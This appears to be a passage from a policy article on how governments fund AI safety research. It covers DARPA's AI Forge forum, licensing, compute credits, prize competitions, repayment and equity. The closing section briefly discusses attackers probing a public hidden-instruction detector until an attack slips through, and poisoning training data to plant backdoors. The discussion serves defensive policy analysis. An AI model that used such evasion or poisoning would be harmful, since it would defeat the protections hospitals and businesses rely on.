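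Outsiders could still miss out, because an open-source licence does not require anyone to publish the code. A university could give its code only to forum members under Apache 2.0, and everyone else would have to wait until one of them released it. But the papers will probably appear, because the forum requires the work to qualify as fundamental research, which US policy defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

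A new tool may also depend on an older invention that the university has patented or licensed to a company. The forum requires teams to disclose such background property, but disclosing it doesn't make it free to use. If a free detector works only with a patented way of reading a model's internal calculations, a small developer would still need a patent licence.

Riverside Research, which manages the awards, will negotiate the binding terms in its contract with each winning university. The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In August 2026 the forum's site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals has since listed the research problems for a second round, and gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule.

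Projects in the first round could cost up to $1.5 million each, half the upper figure in the June notice. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints an official announcement that puts AI Forge at $40 million but doesn't give the number of years. The full amount would pay for 26 projects at the $1.5 million limit.

### What developers gain from AI Forge and what they give

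Developers helped choose AI Forge's research problems, and DARPA tells them they can also "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. If passing a test from AI Forge becomes a condition for selling AI to the government, a developer that helped define the problem may find the test easier to pass than its rivals do.

Developers may also see who is working on what. DARPA says it will share universities' responses to its notice with outside advisers, who may include national security representatives of the frontier companies that join. The responses describe each university's strengths and name its leading researchers. Companies are supposed to use them for technical review and planning, but they would also help a developer recruit researchers.

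A permissive licence lets a developer build a published method into its own product and keep its improvements secret. Some other open-source licences require anyone who distributes an improved version to share the improvements on the same terms. Permissive licences leave more of the gain with developers, but also give them a reason to pay for turning a prototype into a product. This fits DARPA's stated aim of reducing the risk enough for companies to invest in problems that it says industry neglects because they have no immediate commercial payoff.

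What developers give in return is less clear. The plan was for companies to supply computing power and model credits. GovSignals says teams in the first round will use cloud computing and should estimate the model credits they need. These costs fall outside the $1.5 million limit, and the forum has set no fixed cap on computing per project. But its list of participants includes 13 government sponsors and the universities, and no companies. It also doesn't say whether companies or taxpayers will pay for the cloud computing.

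The list price of such a contribution can overstate what it costs the company. Suppose a developer gives university researchers credits that would sell for $1 million, and that serving them takes $300,000 of electricity and other running costs. For the same amount of computing, the gift costs the developer $300,000 if its chips would otherwise have stood idle, but the full $1 million in lost sales if it has to turn away paying customers.

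Credits can also affect who benefits from the research. A team with free access to one company's models will probably test its methods on those models first, so the company learns about its own weaknesses and its rivals learn less. A funder could reduce this advantage by asking several developers for access and requiring each team to test at least two companies' models. It could also ask for the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company time to fix the problem, because customers might otherwise never learn about a flaw that public money had helped to find.

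### Prizes

A prize pays only for success. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Maggie Hassan and Republican Jim Banks, would have the Department of Homeland Security run at least two prize competitions. One would reward advances in interpretability relevant to widely used AI products, and the other capable AI models that resist attack in at least one high-risk use in government or industry.

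Judges in both competitions would consider how broadly a submission's principles apply and how useful it would be in high-risk settings. For interpretability, they would also consider whether the submission is likely to create a standard. The department would have to start both competitions within 270 days of the bill becoming law, and report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first. The bill authorises $10 million in total for fiscal 2026 to 2030.

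The bill had not left the Senate's homeland security committee by September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill relies on an existing law on federal prizes, which bars the government from taking rights in an entrant's work without the entrant's written consent. Unless the department adds conditions, a winner could therefore collect the money and license its method to a single company. The department could probably prevent this by offering the prize only to teams that agree in writing to publish. The prize would then work much like the payment Williams suggests for Celera.

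Prizes also affect who can afford to do the research. Suppose five equally good teams compete for a $4 million prize. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected winnings are $0.8 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that. A frontier developer can easily risk $0.8 million, but a university laboratory may be unable to pay its staff while it waits for the result. The bill would let the department divide a competition into phases, so it could pay smaller awards for early work and keep the main prize for the end.

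A developer might also win with work it had already done for commercial reasons, in which case the prize would raise its profits without producing any new research. This risk is greater in the robustness competition because frontier developers already have capable models and strong reasons to protect them from attack.

### Repayment and equity

A government can also ask for some of its money back. It might give a new company $2 million to build tools for auditing AI systems, in return for 5 per cent of sales until the company has repaid the grant. With sales of $10 million a year, repayment would take four years. If the company failed, taxpayers would lose the grant, as they would have without the repayment terms. The 5 per cent adds to the cost of each sale, so customers may pay a little more and buy a little less.

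With equity, the government takes shares in the company. This doesn't add to the cost of each sale, but the government's income depends heavily on a few successes. Suppose a government gives ten companies $1 million each for a 5 per cent share. Eight fail, one grows to be worth $20 million and one $300 million. The shares are then worth $16 million, more than the $10 million spent. Without the most successful company, they would be worth only $1 million.

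Equity would give taxpayers part of the gain that Mazzucato says they miss when a company like Tesla succeeds. The US government has already taken equity outside research, converting grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent in 2025. But a government that owns shares in an AI developer loses money when its own regulators delay an unsafe product. Owning shares in a company that audits AI could similarly lead officials to favour that company when they buy audits.

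Neither approach suits research whose value depends on free use. A published test for hidden backdoors has no sales to take a royalty from, and no company owns it. If the government charged for the test to recover the grant, some developers would stop using it, and their customers and bystanders would lose protection.

### When openness helps attackers

Publishing a safety method can also help the people it is meant to stop. DARPA's report on the AI Forge research problems warns of hostile AI systems that could probe a target thousands of times a second to find its weaknesses. If a detector for hidden instructions is public, attackers can test attacks against it on their own computers until one gets through, and a hospital that relies on the detector will see no sign of these tests.

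Cryptographers could publish AES safely because its security depends on a secret key. Many AI defences have no equivalent secret, so they may weaken when attackers know exactly how they work. Research on attacks carries a similar risk. The DARPA report says that a small, fixed number of manipulated files in a huge set of training data can create a backdoor. A paper that showed which files work best would help attackers as well as developers testing their defences.

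In the earlier example, open release protected 1,000 businesses and members-only release protected 600. If attackers took two years to defeat a members-only detector but only six months to defeat a published one, members-only release would provide 1,200 business-years of protection and open release would provide 500. Open release protects more overall only if the public detector lasts more than 60 per cent as long as the restricted one.

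Secrecy has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Fewer researchers can look for flaws in a secret detector, and customers have to trust the company that sells it. A funder can often publish the general method but hold back the trained detector and the examples of successful attacks. It can also give developers a few months to install a defence before publishing the details, as security researchers often do with flaws in ordinary software.

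Results shared across the whole AI Forge forum would likely leak to attackers, because the forum includes 129 institutions as well as companies. Businesses outside the forum would still lack the protection those results offer. To keep a detector secret, a funder would need to limit it to the few developers and public testers who can use it.
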